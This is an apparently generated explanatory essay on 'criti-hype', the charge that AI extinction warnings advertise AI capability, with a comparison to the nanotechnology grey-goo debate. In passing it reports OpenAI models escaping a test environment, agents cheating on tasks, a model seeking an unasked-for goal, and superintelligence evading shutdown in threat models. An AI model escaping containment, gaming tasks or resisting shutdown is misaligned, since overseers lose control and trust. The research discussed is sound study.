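# Criti-hype: whether warnings about AI danger advertise AI capability

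## What criti-hype means and where the term came from

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts, and so helps to spread, its promoters' claims about what it can do. Lee Vinsel, an associate professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in a 2021 essay about critics of technology. Since 2023, other writers have made the same charge against people who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity. Some go further and say these warnings work as advertising.

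People inside AI companies warn that their products may kill people. Calling these warnings advertising is puzzling, since companies do not usually promote a product this way. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with a public post about the risk of extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon's claim and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon insisted that the warning was not a marketing stunt.

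Critics replied that the warnings sold the product anyway. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued that insiders who predict extinction are also telling the world how important their work is and how much investment it deserves. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) allowed that the risks may be real, but argued that companies with record valuations need to be selling technology more powerful than any before it, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. The paper *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that alarm "implicitly certifies" the power of AI, and with it the market value. Luccioni and LaCroix make the same charge against street protesters, arguing that their anger at a single thing called "AI"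 helps make the companies' story about it believable.

Whether any of this is right depends on several separate facts, which the word criti-hype runs together.

### Vinsel's definition and how its use has changed

Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted in Jacobin. Hype here means claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence. A critic feeds on hype by relying on a promoter's account of what a product can do to argue that it is dangerous. The critic also feeds hype by repeating that account to people, who then hear it from someone with no apparent reason to flatter the product.

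*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) gives the example of software that some companies sell as able to read people's emotions from their faces. In 2021, the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. But psychologists have found no uniform link between facial expressions and inner feelings, so on Sharma's account the software cannot do what the senator feared. A law written to calm this fear might stop the police from using the software at protests but let employers keep screening job applicants with it. The senator's alarm would also support the vendors' claim that the software works. Sharma calls the senator's fear a "wishful worry" and contrasts it with the "actual agonies" of people whom faulty software harms. Sharma takes both terms from David Brock.

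Vinsel's example was disinformation research, where he thought scholars had accepted the platforms' sales claims about steering what people buy and how they vote. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found the same habit across much of AI policy. Guidelines on fairness, trust and explanation tended to assume that the system in question works, which the paper called the functionality assumption. To challenge it, the paper presented 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI or data-driven product did harm by failing. Because the cases came from a database of controversies, they show that such failures happen but give little indication of how often.

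In this usage, criti-hype comes from people outside the industry, such as scholars, journalists or politicians. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) still uses the word that way, for critics who worry about models that work too well and overlook how often they fail at basic tasks. Popular use has changed. Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, introduced a podcast interview with Vinsel by calling criti-hype a kind of "techno doomerism" and hinting that people who predict ruin have something to sell. By October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the British campaign Pull the Plug, defined criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which applies the term to the industry's own statements.

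Jones defines the term more narrowly than Vinsel does. Jones assumes that the warnings are exaggerated ("hyperbolic") and that people issue them "to promote" something. Vinsel's definition doesn't specify the speaker's purpose and applies to anyone, so it is the better one to test.

### The sociology of expectations

Vinsel works in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. The field had a theory of hype well before the term criti-hype appeared. In the early 1990s, the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente was writing about how promises steer the development of technologies, and in 2002 a group of researchers set up the Expectations Network to study the subject. The approach is called the sociology of expectations, and van Lente co-wrote a journal editorial about it, Borup, Brown and colleagues' *The sociology of expectations in science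 and technology* (2006).

The central idea is that a statement about a technology's future has effects in the present, whether or not it turns out to be true. Suppose a laboratory says that a new material will double the range of electric cars, a claim nobody can check for ten years. A ministry funds the work, partly because a rival country might. Doctoral students pick the topic because the money is there, and a car maker joins to avoid being left out. The laboratory now has funds, staff and allies, even if the material later proves useless.

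*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet demonstrated its value and somebody must keep paying for it. By the time a field matures, according to the Expectations Network, the early hype often looks vastly out of proportion to the results. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) draws on later work by van Lente and others to argue that vagueness also helps sustain hype, because promoters of a technology with many loosely described uses can move the promise to another use when one disappoints. Promoters of insulin couldn't do this, because it has a single use and its failure would be obvious.

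The same paper applies the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves calls the talk around AGI "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation at a date so distant or vague that nobody can check them now. Danger can be part of this hype, because investors who present their bets as a way of protecting humanity's future can describe extreme risk-taking as a moral duty. The paper is theoretical and draws on public statements by AGI's leading promoters. It explains how such talk could bring in money but does not measure how much it did. Claims about the distant future that nobody can verify are also a problem for anyone making the charge of criti-hype, because nobody can yet show that they are exaggerated.

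A warning is also an expectation, and the theory does not require expectations to be pleasant. An investor who cares mainly about how powerful a technology will become might learn the same thing from a warning of catastrophe as from a sales brochure. But the warning also reaches regulators, insurers and frightened voters, and we cannot tell from the theory whose reaction will matter more. Nanotechnology is a useful historical test because its promoters also had to deal with a catastrophe story. Not all researchers accept that expectations coordinate people as strongly as the theory holds.

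### Why critics repeat hype

In January 2024, the novelist and technology writer Cory Doctorow considered why critics would produce criti-hype if it helps the companies they criticize. His Pluralistic article, *I assure you, an AI didn't write a terrible "George Carlin" routine*, was prompted by a comedy special that its makers had passed off as the work of an AI and then, after a lawsuit, admitted to writing themselves.

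Doctorow gives several reasons for AI hype and criti-hype. First, hype wins investors and customers. Second, customers whose AI system does not work assume that they have made a mistake, and keep quiet out of embarrassment. Third, some enthusiasts can no longer tell their own fantasies from fact. Doctorow's example is a US Air Force colonel who told a conference that an AI drone had learned to kill its operator, and who later admitted that this had been a thought experiment. Fourth, critics can make a career of repeating the industry's claims as warnings, an "academic business-model" that Doctorow credits Vinsel with identifying.

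The fifth reason is that hype makes complicated situations simple. Doctorow takes the example from the programmer Jamie Zawinski. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, employed about one and a half remote overseers for every car on the streets of San Francisco, yet the police maintained that they could not ticket the cars because no one was driving. It was easier to accept the company's description than to work out which human was responsible. (The example concerns officials more than critics, so it fits the word only loosely.)

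Doctorow suggests that critics can make a company's claims about its product more credible. People discount what a company says about its own product, but when its opponents repeat the claim, it sounds like independent confirmation. A boss who hears critics warning of mass unemployment may conclude that AI really can do the work. This is plausible, though Doctorow supports it with anecdotes rather than measurements. His complaint also depends on his view, as of January 2024, that AI was nowhere near able to do people's jobs. It doesn't apply where AI can do the job, because a critic who repeats an accurate claim is not spreading hype.

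Vinsel returned to the behaviour of critics in April 2024, in an essay on how scholars choose their subjects. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education at Monash University, summarises it in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complains that academics who say they care about injustice keep writing about whatever the industry has just announced, including technologies he describes as "barely existing". Such topics attract citations, book contracts and research money, while ordinary technologies that hurt people every day go unstudied. Selwyn recognises the temptation from research on schools, where it is easy to write another critique of headbands that read pupils' brain activity and forget to check whether schools use them, which hardly any do.

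Vinsel's remedy is to start with suffering and only then ask which technologies play a part in it. He praises the sociologist Julia Ticona, who found people with insecure jobs in phone shops and petrol stations and slowly learned how mobile phones fitted into their working lives. They taught her that being connected brought its own burdens, which a study of the latest app would probably have missed.

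Selwyn does see some value in watching for threats before they become widespread. The argument about which topics critics choose differs from the argument about hype, because a scholar can describe a rare technology accurately and still have chosen a poor subject, or can exaggerate the powers of a very common one. Evidence that critics neglect everyday harms therefore does not show that they overstate what AI can do.

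### Three claims inside the charge

Vinsel's short definition contains three claims that can be tested with different kinds of evidence. The implication claim, from "feeds on", is that a warning about AI implies large claims about what AI can do. The audience claim, from "feeds", is that people who hear the warning come to think AI is more capable. The inflation claim, from "hype", is that this capability is exaggerated.

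To test whether a warning about AI danger implies that AI is capable, one needs to work out from its exact words what a system would have to be able to do, and by what date, for the warning to be true. A system might be dangerous because of one ability, such as designing pathogens, and still be mediocre at office work. Serazio's joke that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your work emails is therefore not obviously a valid inference. A warning about the systems of 2035 may also imply very little about the product on sale today.

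The audience claim is about people's beliefs, so the best test is an experiment. Researchers would give an extinction warning to one randomly chosen group and a different text to another, then ask both groups how capable they think AI is now and how capable they expect it to become. Surveys are weaker evidence. If people who fear AI also think it is very capable, the warnings may have raised their opinion of it, or they may already have thought it powerful and become afraid for that reason. Even a clear effect on the public would not show how the warnings affect investors, whose money the advertising theory is about.

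To check whether a warning inflates AI's capability, one has to compare the capability it implies with what AI systems do in tests and in use. The result can change over time. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called the fear of losing control over AI "extremely premature" and thought it uncontroversial that the danger was far off. According to Fortune, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for slowing AI development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Such an escape falls far short of humanity losing control, but people now dispute how far off that danger is.

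The full charge of criti-hype holds only if all three claims are true. A warning that raises people's estimate of AI's capability to roughly the right level has informed them, and an exaggerated warning that nobody believes is merely wrong.

None of the three mentions the speaker's motive, and the writers who make the accusation most forcefully often accept that the speaker is sincere. In Jacobin, Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Serazio counts their alarm as part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". A sincere person can exaggerate, and a company that issues a warning purely to raise money could turn out to be right about the danger.

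Evidence about AI companies' motives is harder to interpret than either side suggests. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that the companies sound the alarm while raising capital on a historic scale, but a company that was honestly frightened and needed money would do the same. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the publicity-stunt theory is demonstrably false because researchers were voicing these concerns decades ago, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence of how they use it now. Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

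## Does warning of danger commit the speaker to inflated capability claims?

The implication claim is easier to test when it is written out as an argument. Critics rarely do this, but most versions of the charge rely on something like the following:

1. The speaker says there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone by a certain date.
2. AI could do that only if it were far more capable than any system in use today.
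3. So the speaker is claiming that AI is that capable, or will be by that date.
4. Nobody has good evidence for such a claim, so the speaker is spreading hype.

Step 4 is the inflation claim, and judging it requires evidence about what AI systems can do. Judging steps 1 to 3 requires only some care with probabilities and wording. Step 3 has a problem because it changes "a serious chance" in step 1 to "is" or "will be".

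### How much capability a warning implies

If a harm cannot happen without a certain capability, then every possible future that contains the harm also contains the capability. The capability must therefore be at least as probable as the harm:

P(capability by a date) ≥ P(harm by that date)

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction within ten years at 10%, and thinks that only superintelligence could cause it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.) The researcher may have multiplied a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence in that time by a 25% chance that it then kills everyone. The warning is alarming, yet the researcher believes that superintelligence probably won't arrive within the decade. A colleague could reach the same 10% by thinking that superintelligence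 is certain to arrive and has a 10% chance of killing everyone, or that it has a 10% chance of arriving and is certain to kill everyone. Listeners can infer from the risk figure only that the speaker sees at least a 10% chance of superintelligence within the decade, and they have to ask for the speaker's actual estimate.

Even the minimum rules out some positions. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving by 2036 cannot consistently give it a 10% chance of killing everyone by then. Evan Hubinger has publicly estimated the risk at above 10% within a decade. In the same post, which the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes, Hubinger adds that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, that is, to make such a system do what people intend. If superintelligence is the only danger Hubinger has in mind, the estimate implies a more than 10% chance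 that it exists by about 2036. Many critics would call that far too high, but it is still a much weaker claim than the one in step 3.

The minimum falls further if AI could cause a catastrophe in more than one way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) separates two routes that assume different things about capability. In one, an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human interests and escapes control, which typically requires an AI at least as capable as a person across most tasks. In the other, people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by making a biological weapon, and a narrow tool may be enough. The paper cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers had a narrow system, designed to propose medicines, generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than known agents. If four of the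 researcher's ten percentage points come from misuse of such tools, the warning implies only a 6% chance of superintelligence.

### Future systems, conditional warnings and failing machines

Most extinction warnings are about systems that do not exist yet. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that improves its own intelligence, and nobody takes this as praise for the computers of that time. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected the arguments of people who doubt the danger. A frequent one is that superintelligence is hundreds of years away, so the problem can wait. They answer that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, so one can worry now without thinking the danger is close. Someone who holds this view can agree with the doubters that today's systems are weak.

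A warning about the near future implies more about current systems than a warning about the distant future does. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee whom Newport quotes, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". If a system is going to be that dangerous within a few years, its predecessors on sale today are probably quite impressive. But Marks gives no probability, and "could" is compatible with a very small one.

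Some warnings are conditional, so the speaker need not believe the capability will ever arrive. "If anyone builds a machine that outthinks humanity, we may be unable to switch it off" can be true even if no one ever builds one. This is easy to miss when the warning is detailed. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the view that humanity will have plenty of chances to intervene, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt once expressed by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. They reply that a superintelligence could copy itself to many places, break into military networks and manipulate the public. Although this sounds like extravagant praise of AI, they infer these powers from the definition of superintelligence, just as one can work out what a perpetual motion machine would do to the price of electricity without believing in perpetual motion.

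Other statements are plain forecasts of capability. According to The New Republic, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 there will more likely than not be an AI system that can build a better version of itself on request. This is an explicit capability claim, so critics don't need to infer one. Jacob Coxon's resignation post also contained the sentence "Do not underestimate the power of this technology", which Serazio quotes. Insiders often mix warnings with direct claims about AI's power, and critics are partly objecting to those claims.

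A forecast of harm also depends on propensity, which is what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. In the example, the researcher's 25% covers both propensity and how well people defend themselves. A rise in the measured rate at which AI agents cheat on tasks might push the 25% up without changing anyone's view of how able the agents are. Propensity and capability are hard to measure separately. Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed testing an agent's abilities in a controlled setting, working out the best result it could achieve with them on a new task, and counting any shortfall as unwillingness. Many existing tests do not separate the two. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose and fell with general capability, so when a company reports that a model is safer, the improvement may partly reflect greater capability.

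Step 2 is also too strong as a general rule, because a system can do harm by failing. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument, common among critics of extinction talk, that AI now and in the near future is seriously dangerous only in combination with human weaknesses such as carelessness, malice or, in the words of the roboticist Noel Sharkey, "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". A government that put an unreliable system in charge of detecting missile launches could start a nuclear war because the system was bad at its job. Raji and colleagues describe everyday cases of harm from products that do not work. Newport similarly argues in an essay that superintelligence is a fairy tale but that companies chasing it can still do harm, so he warns about AI while denying the capability outright.

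Only some warnings of AI danger imply a claim about AI capability. A typical insider's warning of human extinction does imply one, but the claim is about what future AI might be able to do.

### What listeners may reasonably conclude

Critics can reply that speakers routinely communicate more than their words strictly mean, and that listeners understand them. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this implicature, which is meaning or implying one thing by saying another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of Alan, who asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party. Barb answers, "I have to work." She means that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so, and Alan understands her. If she does have to work but secretly plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled him without lying.

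The same thing could happen with a warning. Suppose an investor asks a chief executive what makes the company's AI special, and the chief executive says that it frightens the people who build it. Literally, this describes the staff, but as an answer to that question it means that the product is very powerful. The meaning depends on the question, as it does for Barb, who would have meant something different by "I have to work" if Alan had asked about her plans for the day. A legislator who asked the chief executive why AI needs regulation could hear the same sentence as an admission.

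Speakers can usually cancel an implicature of this kind. Barb could have added that she might be able to leave early. Someone warning about AI could add that no present system can do what they fear, and that they doubt any will this decade. A claim of capability is harder to cancel when the wording takes it for granted. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has never cheated cannot give a straight yes or no to the question "Have you cheated again?" "Will we be able to control superintelligence when it arrives?" is similar, since both "yes" and "no" accept that it will arrive. Replacing "when" with "if" removes the assumption.

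A speaker implicates only what they mean to convey, though listeners may infer more. The summary above Seymour's article in Jacobin describes implicature, saying that when insiders warn of extinction, "they mean that their own work is maximally important". But both Seymour and Serazio allow that the speakers may not intend a sales pitch. If the speakers do not mean to convey that the product is powerful, they have not implicated it, and the critics are describing an inference that listeners draw. Whether that inference is justified depends on how good a sign of capability a warning is.

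Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, gives an answer. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's AI has some alarming capability. The listener also thinks that the company would issue a warning with 60% probability if the capability were real, and with 30% probability if it were not. Now imagine 100 such companies. Thirty have the capability, and 18 of those issue a warning. Seventy do not have it, and 21 of those warn anyway. That makes 39 warnings, of which 18 are from companies with the real thing:

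P(real, given a warning) = 18 / (18 + 21) ≈ 46%

The warning should therefore raise the listener's belief from 30% to 46%. If the company would issue the warning either way, the belief should stay at 30%. Only the ratio between the two probabilities matters, as the table shows for the same starting belief.

| How likely the warning is | If the capability is real | If it is not | Belief after hearing it |
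|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely if real | 60% | 30% | 46% |
| Equally likely either way | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Ten times as likely if real | 60% | 6% | 81% |
| Half as likely if real | 30% | 60% | 18% |

An engineer who will lose their career by speaking might be ten times as likely to warn of a capability if it is real as if it isn't. But if companies with strong systems keep quiet about them and companies with weak ones seek attention, a company's warning might be only half as likely if the capability is real as if it isn't.

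The ratio for actual warnings from AI companies is a matter of judgement, but some evidence suggests that it is close to one. Serazio points out that leading researchers and executives signed an open letter in March 2023 expressing much the same alarm as Coxon's, when the models were far weaker and the industry had yet to attract hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, Krueger said that the fear is decades old. A warning that people have repeated for decades, whatever AI could do at the time, gives little information about what it can do now.

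However, Swoboda and colleagues observe that executives in the tobacco and energy industries typically played down the risks of their products. If companies normally do that, one that emphasizes its product's risks may have a real reason to. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company that admits its product is dangerously clever may also be telling customers about something they would pay for, which a cigarette company doesn't do by admitting that its product causes cancer.

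Specific warnings are also better evidence than general ones. A company that falsely claims its model broke into a named piece of software can be exposed quickly, so it is less likely to make the claim unless it is true. If a critic warns about a capability only because the company announced it, the critic would have given the same warning whether or not the announcement was true. Even if the critic is independent, the warning adds no evidence, and listeners who count it alongside the announcement are counting the same evidence twice. Doctorow's worry about opponents who seem to confirm the industry's claims is strongest in this case.

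The calculation poses a problem for the theory that warnings are advertising. Critics who hold it usually say that the companies would issue these warnings whether or not the technology was so powerful. If that is right, the warnings tell a careful investor nothing about capability, and they sell AI only to people who mistake them for evidence. If the warnings do track real capability, listeners who think more highly of AI after hearing them have learned something true. The charge therefore depends on audiences mistaking uninformative warnings for evidence, and it takes experiments to show whether real audiences do.

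Swoboda and colleagues consider the claim that talk of existential risk has increased hype and investment, and conclude that there is no evidence for it. Funding for generative AI did nearly octuple in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT drew in the money, and that the rush of development then made people worry. This is a plausible alternative, but they do not test it against the original claim, and both could be partly true. (One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter.)

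### When one skill serves both uses

Defenders of the warnings can instead accept that a warning of danger implies capability, and argue that it should, because dangerous and useful abilities are often the same.

Computer security is the clearest case. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) described how a new Anthropic model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another, the receiving machine reports which stretches of the data have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but did not check the start. An attacker could send an absurd starting number to trigger a second bug and crash the machine remotely. Anyone who understands this can add the missing check or launch the attack, and the hard part of both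 is noticing the flaw.

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for such work. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and acting without supervision, which made the model better at both repairing flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that skill at attacking can help defenders. Security teams waste a lot of time on reports of flaws that turn out to be harmless, and the model raised fewer of these false alarms, partly because it could check whether a flaw was real by trying to build a working attack.

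But a model can have much of the useful skill and little of the dangerous one, and for a while customers could buy one like that. Anthropic had described its previous model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

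People disagree about how far the link extends beyond security. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argued that AI abilities rise together. He said that across generations, the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in these tasks. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate upwards. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The measurements in *Safetywashing* support Alexander on the narrower point that abilities rise together, since a single general factor explained around 70% of the differences in how chat models performed across benchmarks.

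This correlation lends some support to Serazio's joke that an AI able to end civilisation can surely handle some emails. For general-purpose chat models the inference is reasonable, because a model that improves at hacking has probably improved at office work too. It fails for specialised tools like the one that designed chemical weapons. Two abilities can also improve together for years without either becoming strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and Pinker doubts that AI will reach that level.

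Where the link between danger and capability does hold, the critics would be right that a warning about hacking ability is also a claim about how good the product is. But the claim would be accurate, and a company could not describe the danger honestly without making its product sound impressive.

### Seymour's argument about goals

Seymour has a different objection, to the idea that an AI might turn against people. In the scenario Seymour takes from Bostrom and later writers, an AI picks up an unintended goal during training. It then adopts further goals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because they help with the first one. Finally, it removes the humans in its way.

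Seymour replies that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. It is a fixed mathematical function that runs when someone uses it. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this predicts its output well in the situations they have tested, which philosophers call taking the intentional stance. They may also call the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, a goal. In both cases the "goal" is only a name for a regular pattern in what the system does. The extinction story then treats the pattern as a real cause that can produce new goals, and Seymour says criti-hype "exploits that slip".

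Part of this is right. A description that fits a system's behaviour in tests may not fit its behaviour in a new situation, and the step from "it acts as if it wants X" to "it will therefore resist being switched off" needs its own evidence. But criticism aimed at the loss function doesn't address the worry, which is about whatever tendencies the model has after training. Those may not match what the loss function measured.

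The danger also probably does not depend on real goals. A thermostat has no desires, but it keeps a room at twenty degrees and turns the heating up when someone opens a window. If an AI agent reliably got round obstacles to finishing its task, including attempts to stop it, the people trying to stop it would have a problem whether or not philosophers agreed to call the task its goal. The warning depends on how reliably the pattern holds in new conditions.

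*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's internal states guide its behaviour. The researchers had an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate simple text mazes, and trained a small program called a probe to read the maze's layout from the model's internal activity. The probe recovered a blurred map with the rough positions of the model and its destination. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for this internal map. The model therefore seemed to act on its own beliefs about the maze, but when the researchers altered its internal activity to move the destination, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They conclude that the causal link between these internal states and behaviour remains to be established.

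One of their tests produced something close to the unintended goals in the extinction story. They put a useless key in a maze that had no door. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A believer in the extinction story can call this a small unintended goal, while Seymour could call it a habit of association. The result is consistent with both descriptions, but it does show that training can give a model a tendency to seek something nobody asked for.

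Other experiments find that only some internal features affect a model's behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed models' internal beliefs about their opponents in games and found that this influenced their moves only weakly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) identified internal directions that made the model act much more independently when researchers pushed it along them. Another direction accounted for about 80% of the variation in the model's behaviour, but pushing along it had no effect on that behaviour. An observer who assumed that this direction was a cause because it predicted so well would be making the mistake Seymour describes. The directions that did change behaviour are evidence against the broader claim that such labels never pick out a cause.

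Seymour's description is also a little out of date for AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store notes between calls. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that such an agent may keep its goals in memory as English sentences, and that these sentences directly affect what the agent does. The paper grants that some philosophers would still not call this a desire, because the machinery is so unlike a human mind. But a stored sentence persists over time and has effects, whereas Seymour denies that a language model has any "active persistence over time".

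The best academic support for Seymour is Rajcic and Søgaard (2025). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start from a definition on which a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour, and apply it to a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese, wandering at random fits the goal as well as any other behaviour. If there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants this piece, any piece, or only to stop being hungry, and these goals predict different behaviour. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not the system alone.

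Rajcic and Søgaard's puzzles do not give Seymour the contrast with living things that the thermostat comparison needs. Seymour says that a language model lacks internal goals "unlike an organism", but the puzzles are about a mouse, which is an organism. Even if it is partly up to the observer whether a mouse wants cheese, the mouse may still eat it.

Seymour's argument is mostly about propensity. If it is entirely right, the researcher who gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone should lower that figure, perhaps by a lot. The argument doesn't change the 40% chance that somebody builds it. It also doesn't change the risk from a person who uses AI to make a biological weapon, because that person already has a goal.

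## Grey goo and the effect of catastrophe warnings on nanotechnology

People had a similar argument about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, about twenty years before they had it about AI. One of nanotechnology's best-known advocates warned that it could destroy life on Earth, a Nobel laureate replied that the machines in the warning were impossible, and the US Congress had to decide what to fund. Enough time has passed to compare the warnings with what happened.

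### Assemblers and grey goo

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about a proposed robot called the molecular assembler. It would be about the size of a bacterium and build things by joining individual molecules. According to the Institute of Physics release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), assemblers would be productive because small parts can move very fast, and their products would be strong and exact because molecules are uniform and bond firmly. Drexler imagined that assemblers would build almost anything without pollution and let people live nearly for ever and settle the solar system.

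The chemist Richard Smalley later estimated that a single assembler would need millions of years to make an ordinary amount of material. An assembler would therefore have to start by building more assemblers. In Drexler's example, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds and every copy then does the same, so the number of machines after t seconds is

2^(t/1000)

If one machine and all its copies each replicated every 1,000 seconds, their number would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth, unless they ran out of raw material first.

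The danger was that the machines might use living things as raw material. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler co-founded, reprints the book's warning that tough artificial "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the grey goo problem, though Drexler wrote that the machines need not be grey or gooey. He explained that the name emphasised that something could wipe out life and still be less inspiring than crabgrass.

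Grey goo requires more capability than ordinary molecular manufacturing. A grey goo machine would have to carry complete instructions for copying itself, turn living matter into parts, move around and have no built-in limits. As with superintelligence, anyone who gave grey goo a 5% chance therefore had to give working assemblers at least that chance.

Baum (2003) recounts in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* how these darker ideas soon reached a wide public. In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Two years later, Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel in which a swarm of self-replicating machines attacks people.

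### The Drexler-Smalley dispute

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules, and was a leading advocate of a national research programme in nanotechnology. In September 2001 he attacked the idea of the assembler in a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Under the title was the question of how soon Drexler's robots would arrive, with the answer "never".

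Smalley had two objections. In a chemical reaction every atom responds to its neighbours, so he thought an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control many atoms at once. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so not enough of them would fit in such a small space. He called this the fat fingers problem. An atom might also stick to the finger carrying it and fail to come off in the right place, which he called the sticky fingers problem.

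Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that nobody had proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules into position and let them react, as ribosomes do when they build proteins in living cells. Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water and that biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel or aluminium. If Drexler's machines worked without water, Smalley wrote, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

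In his next letter, Drexler said he meant a factory small enough for a desktop, with no enzymes or roaming robots. Conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, and the machinery would avoid most unwanted reactions by controlling which molecules met. Smalley answered that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

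Neither man settled the question. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* cites work from 1984 in which enzymes functioned in organic solvents, so Smalley was wrong to say that known enzymes must have water. It also describes calculations by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a colleague in which a molecular tool places a carbon atom on a diamond surface. But calculations about one reaction don't show that a factory could carry out a huge number of different reactions without mistakes. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working plan as implicit agreement that the idea could not work, which does not follow.

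Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a molecular assembler. This counts against the view that assemblers were close, but is weaker evidence for Smalley's claim that they could never be built, because few people had money to try. According to Foresight, the US programme had spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology, but none of it directly on molecular manufacturing.

### What the 2003 act paid for

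The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in late 2003 the Nanotechnology Research and Development Act increased its funding. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, described the act in a 2004 article sympathetic to Drexler. Federal spending would rise every year and pass $1 billion for the first time in fiscal year 2008. The products on sale at the time were things like sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

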